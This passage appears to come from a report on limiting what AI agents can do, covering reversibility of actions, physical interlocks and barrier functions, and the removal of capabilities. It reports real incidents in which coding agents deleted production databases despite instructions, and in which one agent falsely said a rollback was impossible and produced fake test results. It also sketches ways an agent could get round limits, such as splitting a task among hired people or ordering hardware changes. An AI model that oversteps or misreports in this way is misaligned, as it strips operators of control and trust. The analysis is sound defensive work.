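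| Class | Example | Share of tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the stock records | 62.1% | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file with a saved copy | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | 3.4% | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open the order database | 7.3% | Ask each time |
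| Irreversible | Emailing a confidential price list | 21.5% | Never without approval |

The shares are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the provisional ones, and most of the others were more severe. Some cases are difficult to rate because it is unclear who can restore the state or whether an outsider might have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi count a state as exactly restorable only if someone has recorded it in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

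Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. Suppose an agent edits a document at nine, a colleague adds a paragraph at ten, and at eleven someone restores the version from before nine. This removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased later work every time. A method that compared all three versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and made no change when they were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so an operator who tests only whether the old state comes back would consider this a success.

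#### Actions that nobody can take back

Deleting an email is reversible if the software keeps a copy, but sending one is not, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. CoAgent labels external emails and payments "unrecoverable" and delays them until other agents whose work might conflict with them have finished. An outbox like Cordon's lets the operator stop a message before it goes out, but only if whatever checks the messages can recognise a bad one.

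Patil and colleagues recommend *damage confinement* for such actions, which means limiting in advance how bad the result can be. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to the bank account. This approach relies on permissions again, but the operator can reserve the strictest ones for actions that cannot be undone. GoEX implements it crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and supplying only that service's credentials.

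Some irreversible actions look like reading. An agent can leak confidential data by opening a web page, because the address can carry the data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of earlier agent tests, including 29 runs in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have stopped the agent at that action in 18 of those runs. A stricter rule, which also required approval for web visits after the agent had read any data, would have stopped it in all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the first rule. Both totals are high enough that people might start approving requests without looking.

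### Agents that destroyed company data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

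The agent destroyed a database, not code, but early reports describe its instructions differently. A report from The Register, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), states that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune describes a broader "code and action freeze" against any changes to production systems, the live ones that a business relies on, which would include the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by SFist (2025) that the agent had deleted data from the production database. (This is probably the database deletion that Stix and colleagues classed as a deviation.)

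The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to the AI Incident Database's entry on *SaaStr*, the agent had reportedly also produced fake data and test results, so its later statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong. Masad promised to separate development databases from production ones and to improve the rollback. Separation would have put the live data outside the agent's actual scope, whatever it had read or ignored.

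PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a worse backup arrangement. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. As Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The volume contained the live database. The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

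The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and intervene. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The access token had such broad permissions that an agent working in the test environment could reach the live one. Railway's interface accepted the deletion as a single call without confirmation, and that call also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume as the data.

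The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, though according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), Railway helped bring about a good outcome. Lemkin could undo the deletion himself because Replit's checkpoints survived. To do the same, PocketOS would have needed a backup in a separate account that the agent's token could not access.

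## Limits on what an agent can do in the physical world

A company can restore a lost database from a backup, but it can't restore a warehouse full of spoiled food or undo an injury to someone's hand caught in a machine. When agents run cooling systems, laboratory equipment, cars or robots, their operators depend on limits that engineers developed for dangerous machines, mostly long before language models existed.

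### Why physical limits are different

An operator can run a coding agent a thousand times in a copy of the company's systems and reset the copy after each mistake. Cars and cold stores can't be reset this way, so tests are slower and every failure causes some loss. Simulators help only to the extent that they behave like the physical system.

Most physical variables are continuous. A database either accepts a command or rejects it, but when an agent warms a room gradually, no single command marks the point where the heat starts to spoil the room's contents. An agent that raises a thermostat by half a degree twelve times may pass a check on every command and still leave the room six degrees warmer.

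Physical systems also respond to commands with a delay. Software can block a payment before it takes effect, but a robot arm keeps moving for a moment after the stop command, and a cold room may keep warming for some time after the compressor restarts. A physical limit therefore has to act early, based on a prediction of what is about to happen. The people at risk are also often bystanders. A cyclist next to a driverless car never agreed to use it and has no way to approve its actions.

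An agent that finds a flaw in a program may be able to remove any limit the program enforces, but it cannot hack a small motor to make it as powerful as a large one.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries to AI. The method treats accidents as failures of a controller to keep a system within certain bounds. The cause may be the controller's rules, its model of the process, the process itself, or the actuators, sensors and delays. A system can also become dangerous even when every component works as designed. For example, a refrigerated warehouse could lose its stock on a hot day because an agent ordered a delivery, the staff opened the doors for it, and the compressor ran at full power but could not keep up. The paper develops its framework only for simple systems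 with a single controller, so it does not yet cover several agents working together.

### Missing and weak actuators

An *actuator* is a part that moves or changes something, such as a motor, a valve or a heater. The strictest limit is to have no actuator. If the loading doors had no motor, the warehouse agent could not open them directly, even if it took over every program the company runs.

The next best thing is an actuator that is too weak to do much harm. Suppose a cold room holds ten tonnes of goods that are mostly water. Even with the cooling off and perfect insulation, a one-kilowatt heater would need nearly twelve hours to warm them by one degree, while a 50-kilowatt heater would need 14 minutes. With the small heater, somebody who checks a thermometer twice a day will notice the problem in time.

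Limiting the power of an agent's equipment works only if the agent has no stronger way to get the same result. An agent with only a small heater can still overheat a building if it can switch off the cooling in a heatwave. A toy robot arm that can barely lift an apple can press the button that starts a 100-kilowatt machine.

Crude hardware is a less reliable limit on what a robot can do than it looks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult robot tasks admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, by training on more video demonstrations. An operator who assumed that a robot without force sensors couldn't put a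 key in a lock would have been wrong.

### Interlocks

An *interlock* prevents a machine from doing something unless a certain condition holds. A microwave oven, for instance, cannot run with its door open. The strongest interlocks are mechanical or electrical, so they work whatever the software does.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows how much hardware limits matter. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to stop the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the same software errors, but with the hardware interlocks in place, it had only blown fuses.

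Chemical plants often have one computer system to run the process and a separate safety system to shut it down if pressure or temperature goes too high. In 2017, attackers using the Triton malware got into the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its controllers had a physical key switch, and commands from the network could rewrite their code only when the key was in the "program" position. Staff had left it there. The malware then caused a fault, the controllers shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. The plant's owners had surely never meant to let anyone change the safety system remotely, but the attackers could do so because the key was in the wrong position.

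Computers that control physical processes, such as pumps and power lines, are called *operational technology*. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). One of the risks it lists is that AI may bypass safety processes. Its four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, to consider whether a given use is justified, to set up governance with continuous testing, and to keep human oversight and prepare for failures.

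An interlock that the AI cannot reach addresses the bypass risk more directly than oversight does, because it works without anyone watching. However, staff sometimes bypass interlocks that stop production too often, for example by taping down a safety switch, and an agent could also ask them to do so.

### Speed and force limits near people

Factories used to keep industrial robots behind fences, which protect people much as software isolation protects files. Robots that share a space with people need other limits. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification from 2016, describes two ways to set them.

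One is to make the robot stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + m

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's, t_r the time the robot takes to react, t_s the time it then takes to stop, b its braking distance, and m a margin for errors of measurement. The usual assumption is that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a halt in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus the margin. At a quarter of the speed and with the same brakes, it is about 0.31 metres.

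The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. The specification gives thresholds for each part of the body, such as about 140 newtons for a hand trapped against something and 65 for a face. Speed also matters because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at a quarter of the speed hits with a sixteenth of the energy.

Both limits hold whatever the AI tries to do, as long as the component that enforces them sits between the AI and the motors and the AI can't change that component's settings. But the force thresholds apply to contact with the robot itself and largely ignore what it is holding, so a slow, gentle arm can still cut someone with a knife or spill boiling water on them.

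Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it has stopped, but a humanoid falls over if someone cuts the power while it is standing. Even the Unitree G1, a fairly small model, weighs about 35 kilograms. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to be a controlled action, so some software has to keep working.

### Operating domains for vehicles

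Any driverless car powerful enough to be useful can also hurt people, so its makers restrict where and when it drives. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, including types of road, speeds, weather and time of day.

The effect of restricting where a system may operate depends on who enforces the restriction. Tesla's manual described its Autopilot system as suitable for certain motorways, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere, so the manual narrowed only the system's granted scope and left its actual scope unchanged. After fatal crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019, on roads where other traffic could cross, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised this design and asked for safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

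Waymo's driverless taxis don't accept trips outside the area the company has approved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose efficacy matrix gives physical action the highest levels, include a Waymo car among their four example agents, and it is the only one that moves about in the world. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it doesn't show how much restricting where the cars drive contributed, since they also have better sensors than people and are never driven drunk.

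A driverless car that develops a fault or leaves the conditions it was designed for needs a safe fallback, which is usually to pull over and stop. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The car braked but hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over was the wrong fallback because the car had not detected where she was. Stopping in place can also cause problems. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars halted in the road and added to the jams.

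### Controllers that take over

Engineers can rarely prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely, but they can sometimes prove it for a simple one. The *Simplex* architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses both. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks how close the machine is to the edge of a *safe set*, the states from which the simple controller can still keep it out of danger. The simple controller takes over when the machine gets near that edge.

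Timing the takeover is the hard part. Suppose a cold room for vaccines must stay at or below 8 °C, and the simple controller runs the compressor at full power. If the room can warm by another 0.4 °C before the cooling takes effect, the monitor must switch to the simple controller by 7.6 °C. Switching at 8 °C could let the room reach 8.4 °C.

Fighter aircraft provide evidence for this idea, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, at the last moment, rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had blacked out. The system waits so long because pilots would switch it off if it interfered with ordinary low flying.

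### The barrier condition in a cold room

A takeover is abrupt. A *control barrier function* restricts an agent gradually instead, and more tightly as it approaches the edge. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is zero at the boundary, positive in the safe set and negative outside it. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the condition for a system that acts in steps, every action must satisfy

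h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

For the vaccine room, let h = 8 − T, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and let γ = 0.5. The next value of h must then be at least half the current value.

| Temperature now | h now | Smallest h allowed next | Most the room may warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 2 | 1 | 1 degree |
| 7 °C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 degrees |
| 7.5 °C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 degrees |
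| 8 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The room can get arbitrarily close to 8 °C but never pass it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by noting that if h keeps at least half its value at each step, then after k steps it is at least h₀ / 2ᵏ, where h₀ is its starting value. If h₀ isn't negative, this bound can't be negative either.

A smaller γ allows less change per step. If the room is at 6 °C, the agent could warm it by only 0.2 degrees in one step with γ at 0.1, but could go straight to 8 °C with γ at 1.

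A program called a safety filter sits between the agent and the equipment. If the agent requests three degrees of warming at 6 °C, the filter changes the request to one degree. The filter works regardless of the agent's reasons, as a spending limit does. It doesn't have to shape what the agent learns, unlike a penalty on side effects.

A barrier function also requires that every safe state have an available action that satisfies the condition. Suppose that in a heatwave the room warms by 0.7 degrees per step even with the compressor at full power. At 7 °C the condition allows a rise of only 0.5 degrees, so the filter has no permitted action. Better software wouldn't fix this, because the compressor is too weak. Vaccines must not freeze either, so a real room would need a second function for the lower limit, and every safe state would need an action that satisfies both conditions at once.

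### What the guarantee assumes

The proof is about the mathematical model of the room. Real rooms can depart from it in several ways.

*The model may be slightly wrong.* *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier can still hold when the model is inexact, but at a shifted boundary. In the vaccine room, suppose the temperature after each step can be up to 0.2 degrees higher than the model predicts. Then h can fall in one step to half its current value, less another 0.2, and can settle as low as −0.4. The barrier therefore guarantees only that the temperature stays at or below 8.4 °C. To protect the vaccines, the operator has to set the boundary at 7.6 °C and give up part of the range. This works only if somebody knows how large the error can get. CISA and its partner agencies warn that models of industrial processes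 can drift over time, for example because a worn pump no longer behaves like the new one that engineers modeled.

*Effects may arrive late.* Suppose each change takes one step longer to reach the air than the filter assumes. At 6 °C, the filter allows one degree of warming. A step later the thermometer still reads 6 °C, so the filter allows another degree. The first degree then arrives, and at 7 °C the filter allows half a degree more. The second degree and the half degree arrive next, bringing the room to 8.5 °C even though the filter approved every request. A filter that counted the warming already on its way would have stopped in time. The thermostat in the freezer hall has this kind of lag.

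*The sensors may be wrong.* *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions* (2025) explicitly makes the usual assumption that the full state can be measured at every step. If the thermometer in the vaccine room reads one degree low, the filter will let the room approach 9 °C. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system meant to keep the nose from rising too far relied on a single sensor at a time. When the sensor failed, the system repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Attackers can also falsify sensor readings. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before its discovery in 2010, played back recordings of normal readings while it changed the centrifuges' speed. An agent that can write to the thermometer's data can defeat the filter without changing the filter, so the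 filter needs its own sensors on a separate circuit.

The guarantee also covers only the moments when the filter checks. If it checks once an hour, the room could warm to 9 °C and cool down again between checks.

#### Harms without a boundary

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone can define the harm as crossing a boundary. Temperature, speed and distance make good boundaries, but some harms in laboratory automation cannot be defined this way.

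In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions, read the equipment's documentation and wrote code for a robot that handles liquids. It successfully ran two well-known kinds of reaction. People still carried the sample plates between machines, but they made no decisions, so they did not limit what the system could make. In a separate safety test, which did not let the system produce anything, the researchers asked it how to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons, and it offered a way to make four of them.

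In a robotic chemistry laboratory, a limit on the heater's temperature would prevent a fire, but it could not stop the robot from making a nerve agent without also stopping it from making a painkiller, since the robot heats and mixes both in much the same way. If the AI agent controlling the robot can't order more chemicals, it can make only what the laboratory's stock allows, and a chemist can review that stock in advance.

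Otherwise, the operator has to rely on the model to recognise harmful requests. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark tests this with hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous instructions to robots as normal ones. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. This is a large improvement, but it only measures how the model tends to respond, and one disguised request in 200 still worked. An interlock works however a request is worded, but somebody who wants to misuse a robot that relies on the model's judgement can keep rewording the request.

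### Robots that general-purpose models can drive

For most of the history of AI, programs were so bad at controlling robots that their physical actions were limited without anyone having to restrict them, but that limit is weakening quickly.

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, humanoid robots on production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers. Another model tracked progress on the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. 凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots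 made, how long each took or how fast the line ran. The 96% success rate would be much stronger evidence if it came from 10,000 attempts than from 25.

Language models with no special training for robots can now also operate them. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written in practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

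The results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its destination each time without moving a package on the way. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Failure at a task is a poor safety limit, because a robot that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to smash the dishes. Practice could also expand what the models were able to do without anyone granting them new permissions, since they entered the scored scenes with the same robot and access they had during practice, plus whatever they had learned.

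How well a model can use a robot depends heavily on how it controls the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, found that they mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. At least for now, a narrower command such as "walk to the door" lets a model do more than control of every joint, even though joint control permits every movement the robot can make. An operator who compared the two only by the range of movements they permit would therefore misjudge which one gives the model more ability to act.

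Results from a test called RoboColiseum suggest that these models still depend heavily on good information. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that removing feedback about how far each movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the system put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four, and in the other two it kept repeating the same failed movement. All four general-purpose models also did worse than a specialised one on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Taking away cameras or memory would therefore limit what a model can usefully do with a robot, but a robot that sees less is also more likely to hit someone.

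It is uncertain how long the remaining weaknesses will last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now take the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the subject looks exciting, but it also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved. Three months is also a short period from which to project a trend. Still, an operator who relies on a model's clumsiness should retest that assumption with each new model.

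### Ordering, hiring and remote control

An agent with only software and a budget can still move physical objects by buying them and asking people to handle them. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop was a commercial failure, but Claude was able to keep it running by choosing the stock, setting the prices and emailing Andon Labs when it needed someone to fill the shelves. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and sold many of them at a loss.

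Hiring people is also becoming easier for agents. RentAHuman, a website where agents can book people for errands, opened in February 2026. Using a person is safer than using a motor because a person can refuse a suspicious job. But an agent could divide a job so that each person sees only a part that seems harmless. For example, one person could buy a padlock, another could deliver it and a third could fit it to a fire exit.

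Remote control may remove even that safeguard. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, predicts that agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any internet-connected device, as they already can with digital tools. The essay notes that language models are still slow between commands, because both their thinking and the network take time. This delay gives an operator a modest natural limit on what an agent can do, since it prevents tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling vase, but not slower ones, such as opening a valve.

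The warehouse's limits apply only to its own equipment. If the agent rents a robot elsewhere, that robot's speed limits and interlocks protect the people there, and the warehouse company neither chose nor checked them. The company can control only the payment account, mailbox and network connection that its agent uses to reach outside equipment, so limiting physical harm again depends on limiting the agent's permissions.

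The agent may even be able to have the company's own hardware changed. A wireless relay for the loading doors costs perhaps 40 euros and an electrician's visit a few hundred, well within the agent's daily budget of 5,000 euros. If the agent can pay anyone, it could order the relay, book the electrician and describe the job as door maintenance. The limit would then depend on whether someone at the warehouse asked the electrician who had hired them.

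## Removing abilities from the model

The warehouse agent could get an electrician to fit a relay only because it can plan several steps ahead and write a plausible job description. Its actual scope depends on its skills as well as its access, so a developer can also narrow that scope by removing a skill. The developer can keep the model from learning a skill, suppress one it has learned, build a system for one task, or use a less capable model.

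### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which sets out research priorities from an international AI safety conference, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and narrow intelligence as that ability in a single domain such as chess.

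Researchers who use this scheme argue that systems with all three properties are the hardest to control, and that the risk stays low if any one is missing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little intelligence or generality. On this view, even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it would know only about driving. It could not plan to deceive its owner or copy itself to another computer.

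The scheme resembles the three pillars of Bengio and colleagues but leaves out affordances. That omission matters for narrow systems that can have large physical effects, such as the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which was neither general nor intelligent. Suppose also that a program balances a country's electricity grid by reading voltages and opening and closing circuit breakers. Like the car, it has autonomy and intelligence but little generality, and it would never resist being switched off. But a bad decision on a winter night could black out millions of homes, and people could die before engineers restored the power.

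So the claim is plausible for loss of control but wrong for catastrophes in general. A narrow system with great reach still needs interlocks and other physical limits. A narrow system can also become part of a more general one. AlphaFold does nothing on its own initiative, but an agent with all three properties could run it as a tool, and could use the grid program's controls as well.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

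A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. *Data filtering* removes text about a dangerous subject from that collection before pretraining, so the model has little opportunity to learn about the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to biological weapons, using a public set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in. A program first searched each document for technical terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contained too few to be flagged. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, a small language model checked those meant for the last phase of training and put back the ones that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power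 used for training.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original four-choice questions right, so the researchers scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models then did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably suffer.

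A harder test was whether someone could train the knowledge back in. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps, or small updates to the model, of hostile retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as those safeguards withstood in the same comparison.

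O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run several thousand. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Even the harmless stand-in datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents also discards useful text. For example, a news report about the war in Syria may include just two sentences on a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

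They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared their ability to predict medical text with that of ordinary models. The largest model was only as good as an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power after document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth after token filtering. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one model's answer to a question included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but not at subjects further from medicine.

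Removing a model's medical knowledge need not make it worse at recognising medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The document-filtered model refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

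Filtering seems to work less well on a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes can develop without any particular text. A developer probably can't remove an agent's interest in gaining power by deleting stories about power-hungry robots. Rathi and Radford suggest that deleting text about how developers test and monitor AI might make a model worse at evading tests and monitoring, but they have not tried this.

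### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* starts with a model that has already learned an unwanted subject. In a leading method called RMU, the developer collects one set of texts to forget and another to retain. Further training pushes the model's internal activity on the first set towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on the second set mostly unchanged. The model then does badly on the unwanted subject, and the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining.

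The word "unlearning" covers two different aims. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, such as personal data that someone has asked a company to delete. It reserves "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or a body of knowledge, the aim that matters for limiting an agent. Removing one textbook's influence would achieve little if the model had learned the same facts from ten others.

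Current unlearning methods mostly fail to remove knowledge from a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research concluding that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does. Rathi and Radford compared RMU, an unlearning method, with token filtering on their largest models. The RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much medical text as the filtered model to regain the ability of an ordinary model, and the gap grew with model size.

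A company can even undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same training. If the warehouse company trained an unlearned model on its own emails, it might restore an ability it didn't know about and wouldn't think to test for.

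Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and nobody else can retrain it. This protection comes from limiting access to the model, so an agent that could copy out its own weights and rent computing power might be able to retrain the copy.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn a dangerous subject but confine the knowledge to a part they can later remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a network for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved part changed. They switched that part off during training on some of the other text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part's weights to zero.

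They tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows how much retraining each version needed to become as good at biology as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps | Biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
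| Removable part | 350 | 92 million |

The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took roughly a tenth of that amount after unlearning, and about two thirds after strict filtering or removal of the reserved part. O'Brien and colleagues report 10,000 steps, compared with 350 here, but each step here used far more text, so the difference in tokens is about threefold. The models and tests also differed.

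The main advantage of a removable part is that it works even when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model learned only as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from about one million. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, it also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, which in the Wikipedia experiment was equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power.

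*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its main model had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch on any combination of the four modules, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The paper compares this to least privilege. A vaccine laboratory could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one, and a warehouse would need neither.

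With complete labels, removing the modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, the model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained with filtering matched one 85% of the way through. The modules did better, but the model still kept a good deal of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

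### Narrow systems and weaker models

A developer who needs only one ability can train a system for that alone. For example, Rathi and Radford's filter needed a program to mark which words were medical. A model with 65 million parameters, trained on educational web pages, did this slightly better than a general-purpose model six times its size, scoring 0.83 against 0.81 on a measure that combines missed and false detections (1 is perfect). Such a program can only label words, so someone who took it over completely could do little more than make it mislabel them.

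The warehouse could similarly use one small program to forecast demand for peas and another to set the thermostat. Neither could send messages to the night watchman. But a narrow system can still be dangerous if it specializes in a dangerous subject. In 2022, researchers testing a drug-design program for possible misuse reported that it had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The program did this without general knowledge, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals.

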